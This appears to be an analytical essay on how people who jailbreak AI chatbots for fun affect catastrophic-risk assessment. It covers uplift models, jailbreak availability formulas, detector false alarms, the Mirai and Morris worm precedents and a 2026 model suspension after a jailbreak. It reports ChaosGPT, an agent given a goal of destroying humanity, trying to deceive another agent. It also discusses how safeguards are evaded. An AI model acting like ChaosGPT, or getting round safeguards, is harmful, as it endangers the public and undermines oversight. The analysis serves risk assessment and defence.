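Selling a jailbreak is a compromise between using it and keeping it secret. Anthropic thinks a misuser is unlikely to buy a good universal jailbreak on the black market, because it would stay secret only if no buyer reported it, even for the bounty. If ten buyers each had a 10% chance of exposing the method, it would have only a 35% chance of staying secret. This argument applies less to sellers of jailbroken access, such as the service that resold Grok, because their customers can use the jailbreak without learning how it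 works.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about people who find a jailbreak themselves. To get weeks of help from it, they would have to find it well before the bounty hunters, red teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. In the waiting model, having more hobbyists makes *h* smaller, so their publishing does some good as well as harm.

Developers could use capture-recapture to estimate how many jailbreaks, as well as how many people, remain hidden. Suppose hobbyists post 20 different jailbreaks for a model, a red team working independently finds ten, and five are on both lists. That suggests about 40 in total, including 15 that neither group has found. The estimate would be too low if some jailbreaks are much harder to find than others, and a patient misuser would most want to keep the hard-to-find ones.

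## Whether attacks made for fun can contribute to catastrophe

A patient misuser with a hidden jailbreak might help to cause mass deaths. It is less obvious that someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for applause could do so, and there is a respectable argument for leaving recreational adversaries out of catastrophic risk altogether:

1. They do not want mass harm.
2. Causing mass harm takes weeks or months of purposeful work.
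3. People who are playing will not do that work.
4. So they add nothing to the risk.

Clymer and colleagues come close to adopting the first three steps in their uplift model. They count a misuse attempt only when a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they assume that nobody succeeds faster. A hobbyist who extracts a forbidden recipe in an afternoon therefore hasn't made an attempt. But they don't draw the conclusion, and they warn that people who aren't misusers may find and share jailbreaks that greatly increase the risk once misusers have them.

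### How strong the premises are

Recreational adversaries can be careless with something very dangerous even if they don't want mass harm. Almost by definition, they don't want it, since anyone who did would be a serious misuser. This is also plausible without any interviews, because hardly anybody wants to kill thousands of people.

The claim that mass harm takes weeks of work is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, because even with a chatbot's answer, someone still has to obtain materials, handle them and produce something that works. The claim is weaker for hacking, where the model's output can itself be the weapon. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open the problem of threats that develop faster than a developer can respond.

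Some people who attack AI systems for fun already do weeks of work. The four winners of Anthropic's public challenge spent about 50 hours each, and one account in the 2023 data kept posting jailbreaks for 250 days. But they put this effort into getting answers, which is the enjoyable part. Months in a makeshift laboratory would be more like the dull maintenance that drove booter operators to quit, with the added risk of poisoning oneself. The premise that people who are playing won't do the remaining work therefore holds well when that work is tedious, expensive or frightening, but fails when building the dangerous thing is itself a good puzzle.

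The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they show only that recreational adversaries won't deliberately carry out a catastrophe themselves. People can also add to a risk by helping someone else, making a mistake or getting in the way of those trying to prevent it.

### Published tools and the Mirai botnet

Recreational adversaries most directly help serious misusers through spillover, which happens when misusers use something that the recreational adversaries found and published. A hobbyist might spend 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak that a misuser can copy in a minute. The misuser still has to do the rest of the work, so the jailbreak matters most to someone the safeguards would otherwise have stopped.

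The Mirai botnet is a good example of how long a published tool can remain dangerous. In 2016 Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman took control of hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and video recorders and used them to knock targets offline, according to the US Justice Department. They were at most partly recreational adversaries, because money was an important motive. They attacked servers for the game Minecraft to make the owners buy protection from a company they controlled, and they rented out parts of the botnet, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports. *The Mirai Confessions*, an extract from a *Wired* feature posted by Dissent (2023), also describes the thrill they felt and their guilt as the damage mounted.

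Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum at the end of September 2016, and dozens of copycat botnets followed, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Three weeks after the code's release, an attack by a Mirai botnet made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. Prosecutors did not think the three men had carried it out, because the code was already public (WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*).

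All three pleaded guilty in December 2017, but their code remained public. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) counts more than 116 variants. People with little skill can rent botnets built from them, and some of the resulting attacks have reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of Mirai's record attack in 2016. Much of that growth must come from later developers and faster internet connections, but those developers started from code that the original three had given away.

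Mirai is an imperfect comparison for jailbreaks. It kept finding targets because many people never update their routers and cameras, whereas an AI company can often repair a model on its own servers within days. Mirai is more like a jailbreak for a downloadable model, which the developer can't repair after release, or a harmful program that somebody persuades a chatbot to write, which still exists after the chatbot is fixed. Mirai also never caused anything near a catastrophe, as its record attack kept one website offline for nearly four days.

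### A worm that spread faster than its author expected

The 1988 internet worm is a better example of harm exceeding intent than Mirai, whose creators at least meant to knock websites offline. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing the worm in October and released it on 2 November. The Second Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes his aim as demonstrating how weak network security was. A Cornell commission suggested a less purposeful explanation, that Morris might have been "a hacker completely absorbed with his creation" (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*).

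Morris tried to keep the worm inconspicuous. Before copying itself onto a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there, and a positive result normally made it leave the computer alone. Defenders could have protected their computers by faking a positive result, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway after every seventh one. He underestimated how many checks there would be. An infected computer checked 70 times would gain about ten extra copies, each of which would check other computers.

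The Morris worm slowed or crashed computers across the country. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* estimates that it hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures in less than 12 hours and patches for all the flaws by the next evening. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which slowed the spread of the first advice. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

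Morris' intentions still limited the damage. The worm didn't delete or steal anything, and a programmer quoted in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* said it "could have been a lot worse" if its author had wanted to erase data. Someone who writes a program for fun can lose control of how far it spreads and still have some control over what it does to the computers it reaches.

The appeals court upheld Morris' conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without permission, but not that he intended to cause damage. An assessor could sensibly make the same distinction and ask whether recreational adversaries might deliberately start something they could not stop. A chatbot's answer on a screen isn't dangerous in this way, but a program that copies itself is, and an engineered organism could be. Most of the trouble in 1988 came from a feature Morris added to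 beat the defenders, which is something many recreational adversaries enjoy doing.

### Destroying humanity as a joke

An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, could also do things its user did not foresee. In April 2023 a user gave ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT repeatedly prompts a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out. ChaosGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*), and the user ran it in a mode meant to continue until it had achieved its goals.

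ChaosGPT achieved very little. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb and planned to attract followers by tweeting about it. It then asked a second AI agent to research weapons. When the second agent replied that it was only interested in peace, ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed and went back to Google. Its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The user's video about it had more than 119,000 views, according to Know Your Meme.

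ChaosGPT is weak evidence of danger, but it illustrates well how the argument for exclusion could fail. The argument relies on people getting bored before they have done weeks of work. An agent can keep working after its user loses interest, so someone could set a destructive goal in a minute and leave the agent running. In 2023 this hardly mattered because the agent was incompetent.

As agents become more capable, the chance that a user will get bored and give up offers less protection. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, an agent that can now do two days of a skilled person's work will be able to do two working weeks' worth in about ten months. This figure is weak evidence about laboratory work, which an agent can't do from a keyboard. The agent would also have to accept the goal, get past other people's defences and avoid being switched off.

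Even a tiny chance of success could matter if enough people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people a year give an agent a destructive goal for fun, and that each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious damage. The chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 2%. Developers could get a better estimate of the chance per attempt by giving agents these goals in a sealed test environment and recording how far they get. The tests should include the crude, silly wording that a joker would use, because an agent might respond differently to it than to a carefully written attack.

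### Serious attempts among the playful ones

Recreational adversaries could also contribute to a catastrophe by making a serious misuser harder to notice. Suppose that 20,000 people attack a system for fun in a given month and two want to cause mass harm. The developer has a detector that catches 90% of serious misusers and wrongly flags only 1% of players. On average it produces

0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 1.8 + 200 = 201.8 alerts

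Only 1.8 of these alerts, or about one in 112, come from serious misusers. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 10,000 players for every serious misuser, so even a small error rate among players produces far more alerts than the misusers do.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with an alert. If reviewers spend half an hour on each, 202 alerts take about 100 hours, which a large AI company easily has the staff to do. If the company reports every flagged person to the police, it will report about 200 jokers for every two people who mean it. Reviewers may also become careless after reading a hundred jokes in a row and dismiss a serious conversation as another one, particularly if the misuser has learned to sound like a hobbyist.

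A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the serious misusers who reach them and clear 95% of the players. That leaves 1.6 serious misusers and ten players on average, so about one in seven of the remaining cases is a serious misuser. In practice the mistakes will overlap. A player who writes a convincing request for a weapon to impress other hobbyists may fool both the detector and the reviewers. Behaviour over several weeks could be more informative, since a player has less reason than a weapon-builder to return with questions about why a procedure failed.

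Reducing the number of players would make alerts more reliable but wouldn't help the detector catch more serious misusers. With 2,000 players instead of 20,000, about one alert in 12 would be real, and the detector would still miss a tenth of serious misusers. Players therefore harm detection most when a developer has too few reviewers or raises the alert threshold to keep the workload down.

### The apocalyptic residual

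The serious misusers in this example resemble the "apocalyptic residual" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom worries that a future technology could make mass destruction so easy that a few such people could cause it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide.

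Bostrom's list of possible motives includes hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and a wish "just to see what would happen". Someone who would use a weapon out of curiosity is a serious misuser and belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This motive sounds like the curiosity of jailbreakers and of Morris, but wondering whether a chatbot will explain a weapon is very different from wondering what would happen if one went off in a city.

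Probably few people in the residual attack chatbots for fun. The middle estimate in the earlier calculation was that 20 million people a year try to get past a chatbot's safeguards for fun. If they were no more destructive than anyone else, about 20 of them would belong to the residual at Bostrom's rate of one in a million. If people who attack for fun tended to enjoy cruelty, and the rate among them were ten times higher, about 200 would. Even then, at least 97% of the residual would be people who don't attack chatbots for fun.

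Recreational adversaries are more likely to arm Bostrom's residual of destructive people than to belong to it. His reasoning about the residual's size helps show why this could matter. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and the number could be anywhere from one to many thousands.

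The estimate follows if the required number is equally likely to fall within each power of ten over a range of three to six powers. Halving a group reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 powers of ten, which is 5–10% of that range. By the same reasoning, giving the means of destruction to 100 times as many members of the residual would cover two powers of ten, or between a third and two thirds of the range. A published jailbreak would rarely have that large an effect, because it removes only one of the obstacles. But an assessor should worry more about how many destructive people can get the means than about whether a few hobbyists are also destructive.

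Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. That might work on some people with violent beliefs, but most recreational adversaries have no such beliefs. Persuading them to report jailbreaks privately would do more to stop the residual from obtaining those jailbreaks.

According to Bostrom, a small residual could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it is either extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. Most cities would probably survive if a small team needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough for a catastrophe. Published jailbreaks could contribute to either situation, but in the case of the pathogen they would need to help only one group.

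### Unpaid testers

There is a good case that AI systems would be more dangerous with fewer recreational adversaries, who look for weaknesses early, in large numbers and usually without pay. Inie and colleagues note that the jailbreak collections a few enthusiasts published in 2022 and 2023 became a resource for AI developers, who urgently needed testers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case also depends on such people. It adds jailbreaks reported on the internet to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

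In a simple model, 200 players and two serious misusers look for the same weakness, and each is equally likely to find it first. The chance that a misuser finds it first is 2 in 202, or about 1%. With only 20 players, it rises to 2 in 22, or about 9%. If every player reported discoveries privately and the developer fixed them immediately, scaring away 180 players would make the system much less safe.

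Many players publish the jailbreaks they find. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how quickly the developer responds and how long someone misusing the model needs the jailbreak to work. A fix within a day would probably stop someone who needs two months of help, but not someone who needs only three answers. If the model is downloadable, the developer can use the discovery only to improve the next version.

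People made a similar argument in Morris' defence, saying that the worm had usefully raised awareness of security. The Cornell commission rejected it, on the grounds that society doesn't excuse burglary because it makes people think about locks. That is a fair reason to deny Morris credit, but it doesn't settle whether the worm made the internet safer. The commission itself said that Unix, the operating system the worm attacked, had many well-known security flaws. About a day after the worm began to spread, Berkeley published patches for the flaws Morris had used, so the worm evidently prompted repairs that knowing about the problem had not.

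The commission also found it hard to blame Morris for not reporting the flaws, because universities and software companies disagreed about whether people should report flaws at all. A clear way to report them might have led to the same repairs without the crashes.

Developers can also pay for testing. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's public challenge would cost $370,000. A leading developer could afford that, but a small one might not be able to. The case for tolerating recreational adversaries is therefore strongest for small developers that make weaknesses easy to report and fix them quickly.

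### Which route matters for which harm

For biological and chemical weapons, the main concerns are spillover and concealment. The physical work is still likely to deter people who are playing, so an assessor can reasonably leave them out of the count of people who might attempt an attack. The assessor should include them when estimating how a serious misuser would get a jailbreak and how likely reviewers are to notice that misuser.

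Recreational adversaries have more opportunity to cause severe harm themselves through hacking. Someone can write and release a self-spreading program from a desk, and may enjoy every stage of the work. Joke goals given to agents also matter most in hacking, because an agent can do much of the damage through a computer. Such attacks would usually fall far short of a catastrophe, but one that spread into hospitals or power networks could do much more damage than its author expected.

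With downloadable models, concealment matters less because the developer isn't monitoring anyone. Spillover matters more because published jailbreaks keep working, and joke goals matter more because only the user can stop the agent. If agents become able to order materials and direct an automated laboratory, the tedium of physical work will protect much less against jokes involving biology, and assessors will need to reconsider leaving players out of the count.

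## Putting this population into a quantitative risk assessment

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues is a good starting point for estimating how much players' published jailbreaks add to the risk. It converts a red team's estimate of effort into expected damage, and its definitions make clear where the calculation leaves players out.

### From time lost to expected damage

The model follows novices who try to cause large-scale harm, with or without an AI assistant. Specialists in the threat estimate most of its inputs:

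- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *H* is the expected damage from each success. (The original calls it *D*, which stands for days below.)
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest in an attempt, by giving the relative frequency of each amount *t*.
- *p*₀(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds without the assistant.
- *p*₁(*t*) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards. Specialists base it on tests of what the model can do.

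The expected yearly damage without the assistant is

*R*₀ = *aH* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral averages the chance of success over all the amounts of time people might invest. Multiplying by *a* gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying by *H* gives the damage. For an assistant with safeguards, the chance of success is *p*₂(*t*), and the formula is otherwise the same:

*R*₂ = *aH* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

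The uplift is the difference, *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀.

To find *p*₂, the model works out how much time safeguards waste. A novice who sends *Q* requests a week to an unguarded assistant needs *r*/*Q* weeks for *r* requests. If evading safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) weeks, the novice gets equally far, but later:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

The red team's task is to measure *E*(*r*).

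In an example with invented numbers, ten novices a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Each novice has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with an unguarded assistant. With only ten weeks of using the unguarded assistant, the chance would be 2%. A novice who makes five requests a week makes 50 requests in ten weeks. If evading the safeguards for 50 requests takes another ten weeks, the novice has used all 20 weeks and has a 2% chance of success. The expected damage is then $100 million a year without AI, $500 million with the unguarded assistant and $200 million with the guarded one, so the safeguards cut the uplift from $400 million to $100 million.

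The paper's equation for *R*₀ contains *p*₁, evidently by mistake, where its definitions require *p*₀, the chance of success with no assistant. Taken literally, the equation would mean that the uplift could never be positive, since safeguards only slow people down. In the example, the assistant would appear to prevent $300 million of damage a year.

An assessor should also keep *p*₂ at or above *p*₀, because a novice who finds the safeguards too slow can work without the assistant. Even perfect safeguards therefore cannot reduce the uplift below zero.

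### Where players drop out and come back

An attempt in this model must be aimed at large-scale harm and last more than two weeks, so *a* is the same whether a system has no players or 20 million.

Players re-enter the model through *E*(*r*). A red team might find that evading the safeguards takes ten weeks, but once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, it might take everyone else an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the developer test continuously after release. The red team may search the internet for jailbreaks and has a budget to buy them, as a novice might. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could conceivably pay.

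These tests can detect a public jailbreak soon after it appears. But the model has no equation for how often jailbreaks will appear, so doubling the number of players doesn't change its risk estimate until one of them succeeds.

The model also subtracts all time spent on evasion from a fixed time budget. But players enjoy evasion, and a serious misuser who enjoyed it too might spend ten weeks of evenings on the jailbreak and still have the full 20 weeks for the work. The chance of success would then rise back towards 5%. Such people are probably rare, but the red team's measurements would overstate how much safeguards hinder them.

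### A jailbreak that stays open

Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if safeguards suddenly failed. Novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen date a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. Averaged over many runs, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's threshold.

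The three-month delay arises because projects still take a long time even when the jailbreak speeds them up. This gives time to act to the developer, who has committed in the safety case to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month. Neither figure is a forecast, because the three months depend on example inputs and Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary. They also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

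The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt harm or when they start. News of it might well prompt someone who had been waiting to act, which would shorten the three months. The simulation also treats attempts as independent, but one public jailbreak would help everyone at once, so successes could come close together, as in a joint attack.

The simulated jailbreak also keeps working, whereas players are more likely to produce a series of jailbreaks that the developer patches one after another. To model that, an assessor needs to know what fraction of the time a working public jailbreak exists.

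### One day in five to ten

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer, though it thought the overall risk of catastrophe could not be quantified with confidence.

Anthropic considered publicly known universal jailbreaks the main threat because anyone could find them with an internet search and use them to get persistent help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It thought six other ways to get such help were each less likely. A person could find a jailbreak alone, get a secret one from someone else, or exploit an exemption granted to a trusted customer. They could also steal the model's weights, use a copy someone else had stolen and released, or piece together help from harmless-looking questions. Players increase the main threat by publishing jailbreaks, but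 they also reduce how long secret ones keep working. A later Anthropic risk report still discusses publicly known universal jailbreaks separately from the other variants.

The 2025 report gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. Anthropic had found such jailbreaks hard to discover, expected to notice them quickly and thought it could usually fix them soon. It also argued that people had limited incentive to search for them, because the classifiers blocked few topics and customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. The argument about incentives applies only to people who want the blocked answers, so it leaves out those who want to beat the classifiers.

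The estimate also concerns attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It provisionally excluded such cases from its main analysis because it thought sustained advice was far more likely to be useful.

Safeguards can also be absent without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful answers got through, it would regard this as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak of the same length, and it expected such periods to be rare. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later disclosed that its classifiers had not covered its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. This doesn't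 contradict the estimate for the public, but the filters were off for those 50,000 people for eleven months. An assessor who studies only jailbreaks would miss gaps like this one, which recreational adversaries did not create.

### How the number of searchers changes the share

Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Anthropic calculate how the availability of public jailbreaks depends on the number of players. A simple formula can provide a first approximation. Let *D* be the average number of days between one repair and the next public jailbreak, and *L* the average number of days that a jailbreak works after somebody publishes it. Each cycle has *D* days without a public jailbreak and *L* days with one, so the share of days with one is

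*A* = *L* / (*L* + *D*)

If *D* is 30 and *L* is 4, a public jailbreak is available about 12% of the time. If three times as many people search independently, the first success should come three times as soon on average. *D* then falls to 10, and the share rises to 29%. The share doesn't quite triple because a new jailbreak adds no time while an old one still works.

The 12% is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, but the 29% is too high. To keep the share at 20% or less, *D* has to be at least four times *L*. If jailbreaks stayed open for ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's range for quick repairs, the next one would have to appear at least 40 days after each repair, on average. *L* also includes the time before anyone at the company notices the jailbreak, so it is longer than the repair time alone.

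The share can go straight into the uplift model. In the earlier example, the novice lost half of the 20 weeks to evading safeguards. If the novice loses nothing on days when a public jailbreak works, the useful time is 10 + 10*A* weeks. If the chance of success also rises evenly from 2% at ten weeks to 5% at 20 weeks, the uplift is

*U* = $100 million + *A* × $300 million

This gives an uplift of about $135 million a year when *A* is 12% and $186 million when it is 29%. Tripling the number of independent searchers would therefore increase the uplift by more than a third, even if none of them meant any harm.

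These figures assume that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as one without safeguards. In Anthropic's public challenge, passing answers averaged about 70% of an unguarded model's score for detail, probably largely because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. If usefulness fell in the same proportion, the extra $35 million from the 12% share would fall to about $24 million.

### Copying, faster repairs and what a misuser needs

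Most new players would not be independent searchers. If 2,000 people joined 1,000 existing searchers but only pasted in jailbreaks they had seen, *D* would stay at 30 days. If each newcomer were a quarter as likely as an existing searcher to find something new, *D* would be 20 days and the share would be 17%. This calculation depends far more on how many people find and publish working methods than on how many play.

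More searchers could also shorten *L*, because a jailbreak that many people use is easier to notice and more likely to be reported. If *D* fell to 10 days and *L* to 2, the share would again be 17%. If both fell by two thirds, the share would stay at 12%, since it depends only on the ratio of *D* to *L*. Searchers may also use up the easier weaknesses. Anthropic expected continued repairs to make its system more robust, partly because training against one kind of jailbreak can help against others. *D* would then grow over time, at least until a new model or a new method of attack appeared.

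How much the share matters also depends on what a serious misuser needs. If jailbreaks appear at random, someone who needs only one day's access and can wait 20 weeks would have about a 99% chance of getting it even when *D* is 30, so tripling the number of searchers would hardly help them. It would also hardly help someone who needs months of uninterrupted guidance, because jailbreaks that last four days can't provide it.

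The share matters most for people between these extremes, such as someone who needs an answer whenever a step goes wrong. It also matters for someone who would act on impulse one day but give up if the system refused. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. If novices could save their questions for days when a jailbreak works, short periods of access would be more dangerous than the model implies.

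### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input of the invented example at a time gives some idea of their importance.

| Change | Share of days with a public jailbreak | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (*D* = 30, *L* = 4) | 12% | $135 million |
| Three times as many independent searchers (*D* = 10) | 29% | $186 million |
| Jailbreaks closed twice as fast (*L* = 2) | 6% | $119 million |
| Jailbreaks open for a month (*L* = 30) | 50% | $250 million |
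| Three times as many serious attempts (*a* = 30) | 12% | $406 million |
| Ten times the damage per success | 12% | $1.35 billion |

The number of serious attempts and the damage from each success multiply everything else, and either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Changing the share of days with a public jailbreak only moves the uplift within a range of $100 million to $400 million. Whether a system's risk is below a threshold therefore depends mainly on inputs that have nothing to do with players.

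Decisions about players are easier, because the uncertain inputs cancel. Tripling the number of independent searchers raises the uplift by about 37% in this example, whatever the values of *a* and *H*. A developer could use *D* and *L* to compare a bounty with faster repairs without knowing how many people want to cause a catastrophe. Halving *L* has the same effect on the share as doubling *D*, and the developer has more control over how fast it makes repairs than over how many people search.

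After a launch, the developer can measure *D* and *L* from the dates on which jailbreaks appeared and stopped working. It needs an estimate of the player population mainly to predict how *D* will change, for instance after a publicity campaign. But the developer may have very few dates to measure from. If four gaps averaged 30 days and jailbreaks appeared at random, a 95% confidence interval for *D* would run from about 14 to 110 days. With *L* at four days, the share could be anywhere from 4% to 23%. A small red team's failure to find a jailbreak is hard to interpret for the same reason.

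### Numbers of attackers in other models

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, but in other recent models AI can change that number. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimate attackers and attempts separately because AI might lead more people to attack and also let each of them attack faster.

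*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines the number of people and the attempts each makes into an "attack-equivalent volume". It multiplies this by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. For players, the two numbers are better kept separate, because a thousand people who each try once produce the same volume as ten who each try a hundred times, but the ten are much more likely to find a new method.

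*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It uses RAND's five levels of capacity and calls attackers at the lowest level "hobby hackers", but its only scenario with these attackers is phishing against financially attractive targets. The paper infers intent from the type of attacker and attack, so its models have no category for a hobbyist who only wants applause.

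The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have evaded its safeguards or because they use a modified downloadable model. This sets *A* to 100% in the formula above. The assumption is sensible for estimating what attackers could do with AI, but it means that adding or removing players cannot change the result.

Experts also found it hard to agree on numbers of attackers. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the inputs for one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, before and after a group discussion. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed one. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play various specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average,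 but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

None of the four factors consistently explained most of AI's effect across the nine scenarios, so an assessor can't safely assume the number of attackers is unimportant. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to a lack of data, since criminals don't publish how many of them there are or how often they attack. They advise against using their exact results to make decisions. The players who matter most for *D* are easier to observe than criminals because they publish what they find.

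### Fable 5 and the severity of a single jailbreak

An estimate of yearly damage is little help to a government or developer that must respond to one jailbreak within hours. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how difficult such a decision can be. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

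The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. Because these were company researchers rather than hobbyists, the episode is poor evidence of what recreational adversaries can do. The AI hacker's disputed claim about Fable 5, reported by SecurityWeek, was a separate matter.

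The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the researchers' jailbreak was. According to CNAS, officials said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

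Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The model had been available for about three days and then unavailable for nearly three weeks.

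Both Anthropic and CNAS proposed ways to rate future jailbreaks. The draft scale from Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain it.

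The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021 could have been severe if no other tool could do the same. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

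CNAS proposes four criteria but gives no formula for combining them. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, the jailbreak would probably rate level 0 on the company's own scale and low on CNAS's criteria for unlocks and diffusion. The level 0 rating would be convenient for Anthropic, which published the scale after the model had returned. CNAS recommends that government agencies reproduce a reported jailbreak and assess its severity themselves, which would make the rating more credible than one from the company whose model is at stake.

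Players affect discoverability and diffusion more directly than the other criteria, since posting a method raises its rating on both. A method known only to someone who wants applause should therefore get a higher rating than one known only to a company's security team. Anthropic's scale would allow this, since assessors can raise a level when they think the score underestimates the risk. They can also raise it when a fix will take a long time, which partly makes up for the scale having no criterion that corresponds to *L*.

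The Fable 5 episode also deprived people of a system they used for ordinary work, a loss that the uplift model does not include. Withdrawing an AI model reduces its uplift to zero, so an assessment that counts only misuse will always favour withdrawal, however many people use the system. If governments withdrew models because of unverified reports, a hobbyist with a convincing demonstration might be able to take a popular system offline, and some would value that more than the jailbreak. Checking first whether weaker public models can do what was demonstrated would make this harder.
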